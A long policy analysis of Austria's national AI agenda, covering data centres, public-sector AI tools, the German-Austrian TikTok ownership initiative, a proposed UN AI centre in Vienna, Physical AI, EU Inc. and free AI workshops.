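The "green" part of the motto is also hard to achieve. Data centres run day and night, but Austria's rivers, wind and sun supply less power at some times, especially in winter. An operator can buy as much renewable electricity over a year as it uses and still depend on gas-fired power on a windless January evening. GLOBAL 2000 estimates that the largest confirmed projects alone would need at least as much electricity as all of Austria's wind turbines produced in 2025. In June, Prchal (2026) warned in *Wie Rechenzentren unsere Stromversorgung ans Limit bringen* that companies might soon build more data centres than the grid could supply. Spreading sites over the country eases the pressure on individual power lines but does not reduce total demand.

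Another ministry is responsible for the rules that will determine what companies build. In September 2026 the environment minister, Norbert Totschnig (ÖVP), circulated a draft law under which new data centres with a connected load of at least 100 megawatts would generally need a full environmental review. In certain protected areas, the authorities would assess projects individually from 50 megawatts. The Greens want a mandatory review from 50 megawatts everywhere. According to MeinBezirk, Google's extension in Kronstorf needs no review because a 2020 decision still applies, while a centre in Leopoldsdorf in Lower Austria needs one because of its diesel generators.

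Pröll's small sites would stay far below both thresholds. As a state secretary in the Chancellery, Pröll can recommend them, but neither a motto nor a roadmap stops a company from applying to build a large one. The province of Upper Austria, which has an ÖVP governor, supports the Kronstorf project for the investment and jobs. GLOBAL 2000 wants all projects halted until there is a national data-centre strategy. The roadmap could become such a strategy if it also covered the large centres.

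### Data as a raw material

The second field of action is titled "Data as the raw material of the future" and promises opportunities for people, business and science. It takes a similar direction to the national data strategy, which Digital Austria (2024) had built around the shared use of data to open up the separate stores kept by authorities and companies. Pröll put more weight on ownership in his speech and said that "our data" must remain under "our control". He was talking mainly about platforms, but the demand applies equally to tax files and health records.

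The government presented its most concrete data project, "Projekt X", in June 2026, five months before the agenda. It extends the Digital Austria Data Exchange (dadeX), through which authorities pass data to one another. When a company applies for a permit, the authority could fetch the company's register entry directly instead of asking for a copy. Under this "once only" principle, people and businesses give the state a piece of information only once. The government wants to connect the company register, the land register, the central register of residents and social insurance data, among others, by the end of 2029. APA-OTS's *Raschere Verfahren durch Digitalisierung* (2026) gives a budget of 15 million euros, although the end of the budget period, "2020", is clearly a misprint.

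The project would speed up procedures and help the administration use AI, because software that checks an application needs reliable data. It would do much less for a company that wants to train a model. Authorities may exchange data through dadeX only where a law provides for it and a particular procedure requires it. Researchers are to get quicker access to register data, but only through bodies entitled to it.

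The term "raw material" is slightly misleading. A manufacturer can make any product it likes from steel, whereas European data protection law ties personal data to the purpose for which they were collected. Training an AI model often means using old data for a new purpose. The national strategy could fairly easily open up data that concern no individual, such as weather, traffic or machine data. Parliament would have to decide who may use health or social insurance data, for what and under whose supervision.

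Projekt X also needs a new basis in the constitution, and therefore a two-thirds majority in parliament. The three governing parties do not have one, so this part of their data policy depends on votes from the opposition Greens or FPÖ.

### AI in the administration

The fourth field, on modernising the state, builds on existing programmes. The auditors had found few common safeguards for AI in 2024, and the government has since moved towards a shared system called Public AI. The federal computing centre (BRZ) runs language models centrally, and the ministries connect their own applications to them, so each ministry doesn't have to buy and secure a separate system. This also comes closer to the agenda's definition of sovereignty than using a chatbot on an American company's servers, because the state decides where its files go and who can read them.

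In September 2026, about 20,000 federal employees had access to GovGPT, a protected workspace for writing, summarising documents and searching an office's own material. Citizens can use an assistant called ida on two government websites. The next step is AI in the electronic filing system, which gives officials three new tools. The first answers questions about using the system, the second searches and summarises the documents in a team's shared folder, and the third answers questions about a single file. The third is meant to help officials who take over a colleague's case or handle a very long one. According to APA-OTS, the Chancellery sees particular potential for handling freedom of information requests and questions from members of parliament.

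Pröll praised the system because staff would no longer have to search long files page by page. But an answer to parliament has to be complete as well as correct. An official can check an invented sentence against the file, but a document missing from the summary is much harder to notice because nobody has read every page. The time saved therefore depends on how much checking an office still requires. The figure of 20,000 employees refers to access and does not measure how many people use GovGPT, what they use it for, or how much time it saves them.

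AI is also to help enter and check receipts from the roughly 1.3 million business trips that federal employees make each year, and a trial should begin by the end of 2026. The Chancellery is working on a transcription tool and an assistant for parliamentary questions, and it wants to add AI functions to the legal database RIS, the business service portal and the open data portal. Checking receipts is probably the best test case of these, since the rules are clear, there are many cases and mistakes are easy to correct.

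So far these tools assist officials. The June reform package goes further and includes a bill to amend the general law on administrative procedure, with provisions on applications submitted by chatbot. Sepp Schellhorn, the NEOS state secretary for deregulation, counted "automated procedures" among the next big steps and said that the best visit to an authority was one that no longer had to take place. Since 2015 Austrian tax offices have been able to pay family allowance after a birth without an application, because the registers already contain the necessary facts.

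An automatic payment such as the family allowance follows fixed rules, and an official can reconstruct every step. If a language model assessed whether someone's circumstances amount to hardship, officials could not reconstruct its decision with the same certainty, and the person concerned would find it much harder to challenge. Taken literally, the 2021 strategy's principle that people must make such decisions would forbid even the automatic family allowance, so the new strategy will need a more precise principle.

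## The agenda on security, TikTok and a UN centre for AI in Vienna

Fields 3, 5 and 6 of the agenda cover security, democracy and Austria's international role. Their best-known proposals are Pröll's plans for TikTok and for a UN centre for AI in Vienna.

### Recognising risks in time

Under the agenda's first goal, the Bundeskanzleramt wants Austria to recognise technological risks in time and to do more than react to what it calls the AI revolution.

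Early recognition requires testing new models for dangerous abilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A government also has to decide beforehand which test results would oblige it to act. AI companies carry out most of these tests. Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries have set up state testing institutes since 2023, and a network has linked them since 2024. Austria takes part in the network only through the EU, so it relies largely on what others find. This is compatible with the Chancellery's modest definition of sovereignty, provided that somebody in Vienna can read and judge the results.

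In September the Greens demanded drills against autonomous AI agents. These would cover the next stage, when a hospital or power company has to respond to a warning. An obvious danger in field 5 is faked video in election campaigns, which the EU AI Act already requires to be labelled.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Pröll had already asked for more than early warning on 7 July 2026, when he stood in for Chancellor Stocker at a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva and called for a "binding international framework", according to APA-OTS's *Pröll setzt sich in Genf für globale KI-Regeln ein* (2026). He particularly wanted international protection for children who use AI. In the interview of 28 September, Heute summed up his position as support for rules like those for nuclear weapons.

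The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows five of its members to have nuclear weapons and forbids the others to acquire them. Inspectors check that states do not divert material from civilian reactors, and exporting countries restrict sales of sensitive equipment. AI already has a rough equivalent of these export controls, because the United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since 2022.

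A ban would be harder to copy. Governments can define a nuclear weapon fairly easily, but they would first have to agree on which abilities make an AI system too dangerous. Inspectors could find the sites where the largest models are trained, because training takes buildings full of chips that use as much electricity as a town. Inspection would fail for finished models, because they fit on a few hard drives and anyone who has a copy can make another. The comparison with nuclear weapons is therefore most useful for the training of new, very large models and much less useful for models already in circulation.

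Little of it remained in Pröll's speech of 19 November, in which he said the UN centre was not meant to bring new bans or regulation. He may still favour a binding treaty that governments negotiate elsewhere, but such a treaty is not among the five proposals at the top of his press release.

### The TikTok initiative

The plan to bring TikTok's European business into European hands began with Wolfram Weimer, Germany's minister of state for culture and media. In May 2026 he told reporters in Brussels that Europe should follow the American example and discuss who owns the company, The Star's *Germany wants to put TikTok 'in European hands'* (2026) reported. In July he said nobody knew where young people's most sensitive data went or what access the Chinese authorities had. He wanted to open talks with the owners and find European investors, according to medianet's *Deutscher Kulturstaatssekretär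 Weimer fordert ein "TikTok Europa"* (2026). He had a consortium of European media companies in mind, Kitson wrote in *Germany and Austria call for European control of TikTok* (2026).

The joint initiative with Pröll became public on 18 November, the day before the speech. Krammer (2026), in *Österreich bastelt an einer TikTok-Übernahme*, reported that the two countries were looking for investors to buy TikTok Europe and hoped this would protect children and teenagers. An age limit for social media is a separate proposal. In their joint statement, Weimer and Pröll argued that companies under autocratic influence should not shape public debate in Europe. Anadolu Ajansı's *Almanya ve Avusturya'dan TikTok'un "Avrupalılaştırılması" girişimi* reported that they called digital sovereignty a matter of national security. NewsIreland.EU's *Germany and Austria push for European TikTok* (2026) reported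 that they also cited unlawful transfers of data to China and the European Commission's proceedings against the platform over elections, the protection of minors and its design.

Weimer belongs to no party and, like Pröll, works in his government's chancellery without a ministry of his own. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger of the CDU, who does have a ministry, expressed doubts about the plan within days, according to *Wildberger äußert Zweifel an Weimers Tiktok-Vorstoß* (2026). Calling the initiative "German-Austrian" therefore somewhat overstates Berlin's commitment.

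The agenda calls for a fundamental reassessment of how to deal with TikTok and leaves the outcome open, with options ranging from restrictions to European ownership or a takeover, according to APA-OTS. In the speech, Pröll said only that more European independence in this area was "worth serious consideration". A week later, when he received Weimer in Vienna, he was much firmer, saying that TikTok was now part of the infrastructure of democracy and could not stay in the hands of a geopolitical rival. *Europa muss die Systemfrage zu TikTok stellen* (APA-OTS, 2026) put the platform's reach at about 200 million people in Europe, including roughly a third of the population of both Austria and Germany.

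Pröll also said at that meeting that, besides who owned the shares, it mattered who ran the algorithm, who approved updates and who had access to the data. A European company could own TikTok Europe and control none of these things if engineers in Beijing still wrote and updated the software.

#### How strong the evidence is

The day after the initiative became public, the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works collected the evidence on Chinese influence in *Chinas Einfluss auf TikTok zurückdrängen*. According to the group, the Chinese state can influence TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, through legal duties to cooperate with the authorities, party structures inside the company and a state stake in a Chinese subsidiary. In 2019 the press published internal TikTok guidelines for suppressing videos about the Tiananmen massacre or Tibetan independence. TikTok replied that the guidelines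 no longer applied. The group also cites a 2025 study that found markedly less content critical of China on the platform.

Such a study can show that the content is rarer, but it cannot easily show why. A company may have made it less visible, or people who post such videos may prefer other platforms. The group says it is unproven that the Chinese state influences TikTok in Europe, but treats the possibility as a serious risk. The argument for a new owner therefore depends mainly on what Beijing could do in a crisis. Users would hardly notice if the platform showed some videos slightly less often.

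### How the United States changed TikTok's ownership

Weimer and Pröll take the United States as their model, where Congress first created a credible threat. A law of April 2024 gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to give up control of its American business. If it refused, app stores could no longer offer TikTok and American companies could no longer host it. Violations carried fines of up to 5,000 dollars per user. ByteDance sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline.

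President Donald Trump then postponed enforcement several times while his government negotiated. In September 2025 he signed an executive order approving the outline of a deal, and in January 2026 TikTok established the joint venture that now runs the American platform. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each took 15 per cent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just below the law's limit of 20. NewsIreland.EU reported that American user data and the algorithm are in Oracle's cloud. The joint venture retrains the algorithm on American data. ByteDance licenses the underlying technology to the joint venture and kept the advertising and online shopping businesses.

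China had to agree too. Since 2020 its companies have needed an export licence for technology that recommends content to individual users. Beijing could have blocked the transfer of the algorithm, leaving the buyers with a brand, a list of users and an app that could not recommend videos to them.

The American solution only partly passes Pröll's test. The joint venture controls the data and approves the software, but it still depends on technology licensed from ByteDance. A European version would probably need a similar licence, at least at first, because TikTok Europe has never been a complete company with its own algorithm.

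### What the EU and its member states could do

The EU has no law like the American one, and its existing powers are much better suited to changing how TikTok behaves than who owns it.

| Option | Who decides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on official devices | Each government, for its own staff | Does not affect the public |
| Fines and orders under the Digital Services Act (DSA) | European Commission, subject to the EU courts | Needs a breach of the DSA, and Chinese ownership is not one |
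| Temporary block under the DSA | Irish regulator and an Irish court, also at the Commission's request | Only for serious, continuing breaches that involve a crime threatening life or safety |
| Stop to data transfers | Irish data protection authority, subject to the courts | Covers personal data and leaves the algorithm alone |
| Ban through EU sanctions | All 27 governments | One government can prevent it |
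| Forced sale under a new EU law | Commission proposal, European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments | Years of negotiation, then probably a court case |
| Voluntary sale | ByteDance, the buyers and the Chinese government, with a likely EU merger review | ByteDance has to want it |

Austria used the mildest option in 2023, when it banned TikTok from the work phones of federal officials. It cannot do much more alone, because TikTok has its European headquarters in Dublin and EU law leaves the supervision of online services mainly to the country where they are established. Google, Meta and TikTok challenged a 2021 Austrian law that imposed duties on large platforms, and in 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a member state may not impose such general duties on services based in another. A member state can still take measures against a particular service, for example for public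 security, but it normally has to notify the Commission and ask the home country to act first.

The Commission can act for the whole EU under the DSA and fine a company up to six per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, but it is slow. It opened its first case against TikTok in February 2024, over issues including addictive design and the protection of minors. More than two and a half years later, on 6 November 2026, it issued preliminary findings on how the algorithm amplifies potentially harmful content. Weimer and Pröll conclude that rules alone cannot deal with the security risks, according to Euronews' *Deutschland und Österreich fordern europäische Kontrolle über TikTok-Europageschäft* (2026). The length of the case partly supports their conclusion, although a forced sale would hardly be quicker.

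Data protection law has produced a stronger order, but so far no result that would satisfy the two politicians. In May 2025 the Irish authority fined TikTok 530 million euros over transfers to China and ordered it to stop them unless it complied with EU law within six months. TikTok went to court, and that November an Irish court allowed the transfers to continue, according to MLex's *TikTok must notify users about data transfers to China, German DPA says* (2025).

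The nearest precedent for an outright ban is the EU's ban on the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik, including their online channels. The EU imposed it through sanctions in March 2022, a few days after Russia invaded Ukraine. All member states agreed because a war had just begun. Unanimity against a Chinese company with some 200 million users would be much harder to reach, particularly as China could retaliate against European exports.

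Forcing a sale of TikTok would require a new law. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, allows the Commission to order a company to sell part of its business only after repeated breaches of that act. A law aimed at foreign control would normally need the support of Parliament and at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Germany and Austria together have about a fifth of the population, so they would need at least 13 more countries with about another 44 per cent. Ireland would not have a veto, but it has a strong interest in TikTok, which employs many people in Dublin.

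Weimer presented the initiative to the EU's culture ministers on 20 November, and Pröll planned to seek more partners at the telecoms ministers' meeting on 2 December. He referred to a declaration on digital sovereignty that Austria had initiated and all member states had signed a year earlier. The declaration is not legally binding, as MLex's *Digital sovereignty declaration signed by all EU member states* (2025) pointed out, so a government's signature is weak evidence of how it would vote on TikTok.

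### TikTok's answer and the critics

TikTok dismissed the idea as "Unsinn" (nonsense), Michaeler reported on 25 November in *TikTok erteilt Pröll eine deftige Absage* (2026). Weimer and Pröll invited the company to talks anyway. Weimer wants the European alliance in place by the end of 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weimer dringt auf TikTok-Allianz in Europa bis Ende 2027* (2026).

The refusal is hardly surprising. ByteDance gave up control in the United States because it would otherwise have lost the market, and it currently faces no such threat in Europe. The most realistic route is therefore to prepare a law first and negotiate while it goes through the institutions. An alliance of willing governments could help with that, but an invitation to talks gives ByteDance no reason to offer more than additional safeguards.

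The price could be another obstacle. The US vice president, JD Vance, valued TikTok's American business at about 14 billion dollars in September 2025, which many analysts thought far too low. TikTok then had about 170 million American users. At the same price per user, the European business would cost nearly 16 billion dollars, based on epicenter.works' count of 189 million users. European users bring in less advertising money, so the business may be worth less than that, but it would still be a very large purchase for most European media groups.

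Some critics reject the whole plan. In July, when only Weimer was promoting it, Walsroder Zeitung's *Tiktok und eine Quatsch-Idee* (2026) described it as one in a series of headline-grabbing ideas from the minister. Criticism from epicenter.works is more useful because the group shares the plan's aim. It welcomes the prospect of less Chinese influence, which it considers good for free expression, but argues that a European owner alone would not make TikTok a better platform and that the EU must act more firmly against harmful recommendation algorithms.

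This objection is convincing. A European owner would earn money from the same advertisements and have the same reason to keep teenagers watching. A consortium of media companies would add a conflict of interest, since its members could decide how prominently the platform shows their own news and their competitors'. Pröll complained in the speech that platforms collect European data, encourage addiction and displace traditional media. A sale could help with data collection. The other two complaints also apply to American platforms, and he has not proposed that Europeans buy Instagram or YouTube.

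### A UN centre in Vienna

Chancellor Stocker announced the proposal for a UN centre on 28 October 2026, as Frings reported in *Kanzler möchte KI-Zentrum der UNO nach Wien holen* (2026). He linked it to Austria's two-year term on the UN Security Council, which begins in January 2027. The seat will bring the government attention and meetings but little power over the proposal, because the General Assembly sets up and funds most of the UN's civilian bodies.

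According to APA-OTS, the centre would bring together independent scientific findings, have international experts examine what powerful AI systems can do, and help states find a common basis for responsible decisions. "AI for peace and development" is one possible focus. The ÖVP's human rights spokeswoman, Gudrun Kugler, supported an independent centre of this kind in APA-OTS's *Kugler* (2026).

The government's most prominent supporter is Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made today's AI possible. According to the Chancellery, he welcomed the initiative as an important contribution to international cooperation. Pröll cited his warning that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it. Hinton goes further than the Austrian proposal. In October 2025 he signed an appeal to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable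 than humans, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

Pröll's exclusion of bans and regulation thus narrows the plan. As late as 2 November, Vindobona's *Austria and AI Governance* (2026) described the aim as a global hub for AI regulation and security research. The narrower version may win support more easily. The US government publicly rejected central international control of AI in 2025, and most of the companies whose systems the centre would want to examine are American.

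#### The existing scientific panel

The UN already has a body for the first task. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research in an annual report. They do not test AI systems or tell governments what to do. The United States nevertheless voted against their appointment in February 2026. Their first report covers seven subject areas and was the basis for the Geneva conference that Pröll attended in July. According to APA-OTS, its main warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI and that access to the technology is unfairly distributed around the world. At the conference, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, states can discuss such findings, which is close to the centre's third task.

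The second task, examining powerful systems, would therefore be the centre's main addition. The panel can report that published tests disagree, while a centre with its own laboratory could repeat them. It would need a lot of computing power, experts whom AI companies also want to hire, and access to models, preferably before release. Britain gave its state institute an initial 100 million pounds in 2023, and even that institute depends largely on companies' willingness to cooperate. A UN centre would also have to persuade governments that it would not pass one country's technical secrets to another.

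#### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The natural comparison for a UN centre for AI in Vienna is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has been based in the city since 1957. The agency promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it for weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept the agency's inspections. They declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations using their own measurements, seals and cameras. If a country does not comply, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can report it to the UN Security Council.

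The Austrian centre, as Pröll describes it, would have expertise but no right to inspect. It would resemble the IAEA's scientific and development work more than its nuclear safeguards. This is a sensible start, because governments cannot agree on limits for dangerous systems until they have a common way of measuring them. But a company could refuse, without consequence, to let the centre examine its model.

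#### Mandate, money and legal footing

The centre's tasks, funding and institutional home are still undecided, and "under the roof of the United Nations" could mean several different things.

A treaty would give the centre the firmest basis. The IAEA has its own treaty and its own budget of more than 400 million euros a year, and is formally independent of the UN. Negotiating and ratifying such a treaty takes years, but work can begin earlier. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has never entered into force, yet its preparatory commission, also in Vienna, runs a worldwide network of stations that has detected North Korea's nuclear tests.

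A General Assembly resolution would be quicker and needs only a majority, but the UN has been cutting posts and spending since 2025, so its regular budget is unlikely to fund a new laboratory. The easiest solution would be a small centre attached to an existing UN institute and paid for largely by Austria. The UN's crime research institute runs a centre for AI and robotics in The Hague on this model, with Dutch support. Austria already lets the UN use a large office complex in Vienna for seven cents a year. A laboratory would cost more than a building, however, and Austria would have to find partners for it or settle for a centre that mainly holds conferences.

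Süleyman Zorba of the Greens called Vienna a good location on the day Stocker made the proposal. In APA-OTS's *Zorba/Grüne zu Stocker* (2026), he added that the government should first do its work at home and set up the AI authority that EU law had required for more than a year.

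## The agenda on industry, new companies and skills

Fields 7 to 11 of the agenda cover skills, AI in existing companies, industrial AI, start-ups and European company law. Pröll's main proposal in these fields is a mission for Physical AI. *Physical AI* (2026), a report by the German digital industry association Bitkom, defines the term as AI systems that can perceive and understand the physical world, draw conclusions and act in it. These systems combine AI models with sensors, robotics and models of how real objects behave.

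### An assembly line that adapts

The confederation of German employers (BDA, 2026) gives the example of an assembly line that adjusts to new products without help from technical staff. At one station, a robot might push a metal shaft into a pump housing.

On a conventional line, an engineer programs every movement. The robot always goes to the same point, so a clamp has to hold each pump housing in exactly the right position. When the company switches to a different pump, the engineer has to fit a new clamp and write and test a new program while the station stands idle. This pays off for 100,000 identical pumps but hardly for 200.

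With Physical AI, a camera films the housing wherever it lies, and a model calculates its position. Software then plans the grip and the movement. While the robot pushes the shaft in, sensors in its wrist measure the resistance, and the controller corrects the angle if the shaft jams. Developers can train much of this in a simulation, where a virtual robot repeats the task many thousands of times without breaking anything. A small manufacturer could then produce short runs at a reasonable cost.

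Reliability is the main difficulty. A station that handles 2,000 housings per shift and fails on one per cent of them stops 20 times. If a worker needs five minutes to clear each fault, the station loses 100 minutes, more than a fifth of an eight-hour shift. An office assistant with the same error rate could still be very useful. Safety rules also slow deployment. Under the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, an outside body has to check safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning.

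Physical AI is still rare in factories. In a survey by Bitkom (2026), 6 per cent of German industrial companies said they already used it and 28 per cent said they planned to. A stated plan does not commit a company to buy, so the second figure is weak evidence of future sales. But Germany is the most important export market for Austrian manufacturers, and most of their potential customers there have not yet chosen a supplier.

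### What the mission would consist of

According to APA-OTS, the mission is to bring together researchers, industry and innovative mid-sized firms to develop the next generation of intelligent machines and production systems. News.at quoted Pröll's aim that the factory, machine or energy system of the future should always contain some Austrian technology. This target would be very easy to meet, because a single Austrian sensor in an imported machine would count.

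In research policy, a "mission" usually has a measurable goal and a deadline. The EU's mission for cities, for example, aims for 100 climate-neutral cities by 2030. Pröll has so far named only the Austrian mission's subject and participants. Like the agenda as a whole, it has no budget, targets or assigned ministries, so it currently looks more like a network. A suitable goal might be for a set number of small manufacturers to be able to retrain their own robots by a certain year.

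The federation of Austrian industry (Industriellenvereinigung) wants "Reallabore", real-world laboratories in which companies can try out AI under working conditions and so bring it to market sooner (IV, 2026). These would be particularly useful for Physical AI, because a small firm cannot stop its only production line for a month of experiments. Universities in Vienna, Graz and Linz already run pilot factories that the mission could build on.

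### Strong research and a weak industrial economy

It makes sense to start with industry because manufacturers have data that nobody can download from the internet, such as measurements of force, temperature and vibration in their machines and records of rejected parts. Austria also spends more than three per cent of its economic output on research and development, one of the highest shares in the EU, and companies carry out most of this work. At a press conference in September, the federation's president, Georg Knill, called industry the central engine of Austrian innovation (IV, 2026).

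Emmi AI, a company in Linz, fits the plan. It trains models to imitate slow physical simulations, such as those of air flow, so that engineers can test many more designs. APA-OTS's *Hattmannsdorfer und Pröll* (2026) reported on a July visit by Pröll and the economy minister, who discussed how to move technology from research into factories faster. A specialised product like this needs far less computing power than a general chatbot, and manufacturers in any country can buy it.

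The state of Austrian industry is a reason for caution. *Industriestrategie 2035 Kompakt*, the economy ministry's (BMWET) summary of the government's industrial strategy, puts industry's share of economic output at 16.9 per cent in 2024. The ministry wants to raise this to 20 per cent and bring Austria into the OECD's top ten for industrial output. To reach 20 per cent by 2035, industry would have to grow almost two percentage points a year faster than the rest of the economy from 2024. The economy as a whole shrank in both 2023 and 2024, and industry suffered badly.

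The strategy contains 117 measures. In INDUSTRIEMAGAZIN's *Christoph Neumayer*, the IV's secretary general welcomed it as an important signal but warned that Austria had a structural competitiveness problem. Physical AI can reduce waste and machine downtime, but it does much less for a company losing orders because of its energy costs.

The other difficulty is competition from Germany and Japan, which have similar strengths, and from China, where factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Large AI companies are also developing general models for robots. If these work well on any machine, Austrian manufacturers may end up buying the most valuable component abroad and earning their money by adapting it. That could still be a good business for specialised firms, though a smaller one than the mission's description suggests. On balance, Pröll's focus on industry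 is more realistic than trying to compete with the makers of the largest models, but it does not guarantee Austria a leading position.

### AI in existing companies

Field 8 concerns companies that will use AI without developing any, which far outnumber those that develop it. According to official statistics, about one in five Austrian companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2024, roughly double the share in 2021. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) gave lower figures for the EU as a whole: 13.5 per cent of businesses and 12.6 per cent of small and medium-sized ones. These surveys count any company that uses at least one kind of AI, so an office with a translation program counts as much as a factory with self-adjusting robots.

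In a newer survey, the consultancy McKinsey found that the "AI maturity" of companies in the IV's AI task force had risen markedly within a year, according to IV's *Österreichs Industrie steigert KI-Reifegrad* (2026). The gap between leaders and laggards had also grown. That gap could well be wider across all of Austrian industry, because the task force exists to speed up the use of AI and its members are probably more interested in the subject than the average manufacturer.

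This suggests that field 8 should concentrate on the laggards. The economic research institute EcoAustria (2024) had already recommended supporting smaller companies in particular. Neumayer told companies that AI creates value in their core processes, not through pilot projects alone. The retailers' association, Handelsverband (2026), said AI could improve the availability of goods and leave more time for advising customers, and welcomed affordable access to AI and practical training.

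Much of the help for companies predates the agenda. The task force, founded in 2025, connects more than 150 participants from established companies, IT firms, start-ups and research. IV wants all companies to have access to the planned Austrian AI factory and existing grants with as few obstacles as possible. The mission for Physical AI is new but builds on the industrial strategy. Companies that need help this winter will mostly have to rely on the older programmes.

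### EU Inc.

When Pröll presented the mission, he also called for EU Inc., a common European company form that founders could choose instead of a national one. It belongs to field 11, on founding and expanding companies in Europe. The European Commission proposed the necessary regulation in March 2026.

Suppose two engineers in Graz have an investor in Munich and a developer in Madrid, and want to sell software for machines across Europe. Today they would probably found an Austrian limited company (GmbH). The table compares the main steps.

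| Step | GmbH | EU Inc. as the Commission proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Founding documents | Normally a notarial deed, which is also possible by video | Standard documents online |
| Starting capital | 10,000 euros, at least half of it paid in | No minimum |
| Registration | Application to the Austrian company register | Within 48 hours, for less than 100 euros |
| Tax numbers | Separate contact with the tax office | Authorities reuse the data from the registration |
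| New investor | Notarial deed to transfer shares | Digital procedure |
| Shares for employees | National rules that differ between countries | Common option plan, with tax due when employees sell |

The first three rows would save the engineers some time and a moderate amount of money. The investor in Munich would benefit more, because she would not need a lawyer to explain Austrian company law before every investment. After a few years, investors and courts across Europe would know the company form, much as American investors know companies registered in Delaware.

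EU Inc. would standardise only some of the rules that founders face. A company would still be registered in one member state and pay tax under national law, and a developer it employed in Madrid would still have a Spanish employment contract and Spanish social insurance. Austria has removed some obstacles itself. Since 2024, founders have been able to choose the FlexCo, a flexible company form that makes it easier to transfer shares and give employees a stake, though foreign investors have to learn its rules too.

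#### Where the legislation stands

The European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments have to approve the regulation, and the Commission asked them to agree by the end of 2026. On 20 November, the Austrian Economic Chamber was still calling EU Inc. an initiative, though an important one (WKÖ, 2026). After an agreement, member states will need time to connect their registers.

The Commission made an earlier attempt in 2008, when it proposed a European private company. The proposal needed the consent of every government, but governments could not agree on matters such as employees' rights on company boards, and the Commission eventually withdrew it. The same dispute could return. The European Trade Union Confederation, to which Austria's trade union federation ÖGB belongs, has warned that companies could use a new European form to avoid national protections for workers.

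Austria has about two per cent of the EU's population and one vote among 27 governments, so it can do little to speed up the decision. It can do more at home by preparing the company register and not adding requirements of its own. WKÖ warned against such "gold plating". The justice ministry, which the SPÖ holds, is responsible for company law, and Austrian notaries have an interest in keeping their role in founding companies. Pröll therefore has to negotiate in Vienna as well as in Brussels.

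#### Capital for growth

Field 10 promises to help AI companies grow from an idea to the market. Cheaper registration does little for a start-up that needs 20 million euros to build and certify its machines, and many Austrian companies have to look abroad for that much money. The IV and the Economic Chamber want better access to capital. In 2024, EcoAustria recommended that the state use public support to attract private risk capital.

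BMWET's *Industriestrategie Österreich 2035* has its own field for cutting bureaucracy and for finance, so the national AI strategy could use the same instruments. Hardware companies are harder to finance than software companies. A software company can serve a thousand customers for little more than it costs to serve ten, whereas a robot manufacturer has to pay for parts, factory space and maintenance staff before it earns anything. A country that focuses on Physical AI therefore needs patient investors even more than one that focuses on software does.

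### The workshops

The first measure to start was in Field 7. APA-OTS's *1.000 kostenlose KI-Workshops starten österreichweit am 30. November* (2026) described around 1,000 AI workshops as the agenda's first concrete priority. They are part of "Digital Überall" (digital everywhere), a programme that has offered free courses since 2024 and is to hold about 3,000 new workshops in all by the end of 2027. The rest cover smartphones and the internet for older people, online public services, and recognising false information.

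Each workshop lasts three teaching units, or a little over two hours. Participants learn the basics of how AI works and try out applications for tasks such as writing a text or preparing information. They can also practise spotting wrong answers and manipulated content and protecting their personal data. They need no technical knowledge. A separate format, "She goes AI", is for women.

Municipalities and associations have been able to book workshops since 18 November and organise them locally with one of 58 education providers, including adult education centres and charities. Individuals have been able to register since 30 November, as Heute's *1.000 Gratis-KI-Kurse für Österreich starten* (2026) reported. The courses are free, so the state has to pay the providers. If each workshop cost 1,000 euros, which is only an assumption, the AI workshops would cost about a million euros in total.

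#### How many people they can reach

By November 2026 the programme had held more than 7,000 workshops and workshop series with around 70,000 attendances, so ten people per workshop is a reasonable estimate. At that size, 1,000 AI workshops would reach about 10,000 people, or about 0.11 per cent of Austria's 9.2 million inhabitants. Groups of 20 would double that share. Even all 3,000 workshops, with ten people each, would reach only about one inhabitant in 300, and fewer if some people attend twice.

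The programme reaches people whom other courses miss. According to APA-OTS, 53.3 per cent of earlier participants had taken no digital skills training in the previous three years, and the workshops reached about half of Austria's municipalities. Of the participants who answered a survey, 94 per cent were very or fairly satisfied, which is encouraging but does not measure what they learned.

Sixty-one per cent of them were over 55. If the AI workshops attract a similar audience, only about 3,900 of the 10,000 participants will be 55 or younger. The programme can protect people from fraud and make them less afraid of the technology, but it is far too small and too short to prepare the workforce for AI.

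*Aktionsplan KI-Kompetenzen Österreich auf einen Blick* (Bundeskanzleramt, 2026), the Chancellery's short version of the July action plan on AI skills, noted that the use of AI was growing faster than knowledge and trust. Reaching even one per cent of the population would take about 9,200 workshops of the present size. Employers, schools and television could reach many more people, and workshop participants may pass on some of what they learn.

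### Jobs, employers and employees

The Bundeskanzleramt presents AI mainly as an opportunity for the labour market. It expects AI to make companies more productive, help with the shortage of skilled workers, relieve people of routine tasks and allow new industries to develop. It also concedes that technological progress guarantees neither economic success nor social cohesion.

The argument about skilled workers is plausible, since a large generation is now retiring. But unemployment, by the Austrian definition, was above 7 per cent in 2025, so many people could not find work even while companies were short of staff. AI can reduce the shortage where it takes over tasks that companies cannot find anyone to do. But in an accounts department, it may replace people who cannot easily become electricians or nurses. Whether the labour market benefits depends heavily on retraining, which requires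 more than a two-hour introduction.

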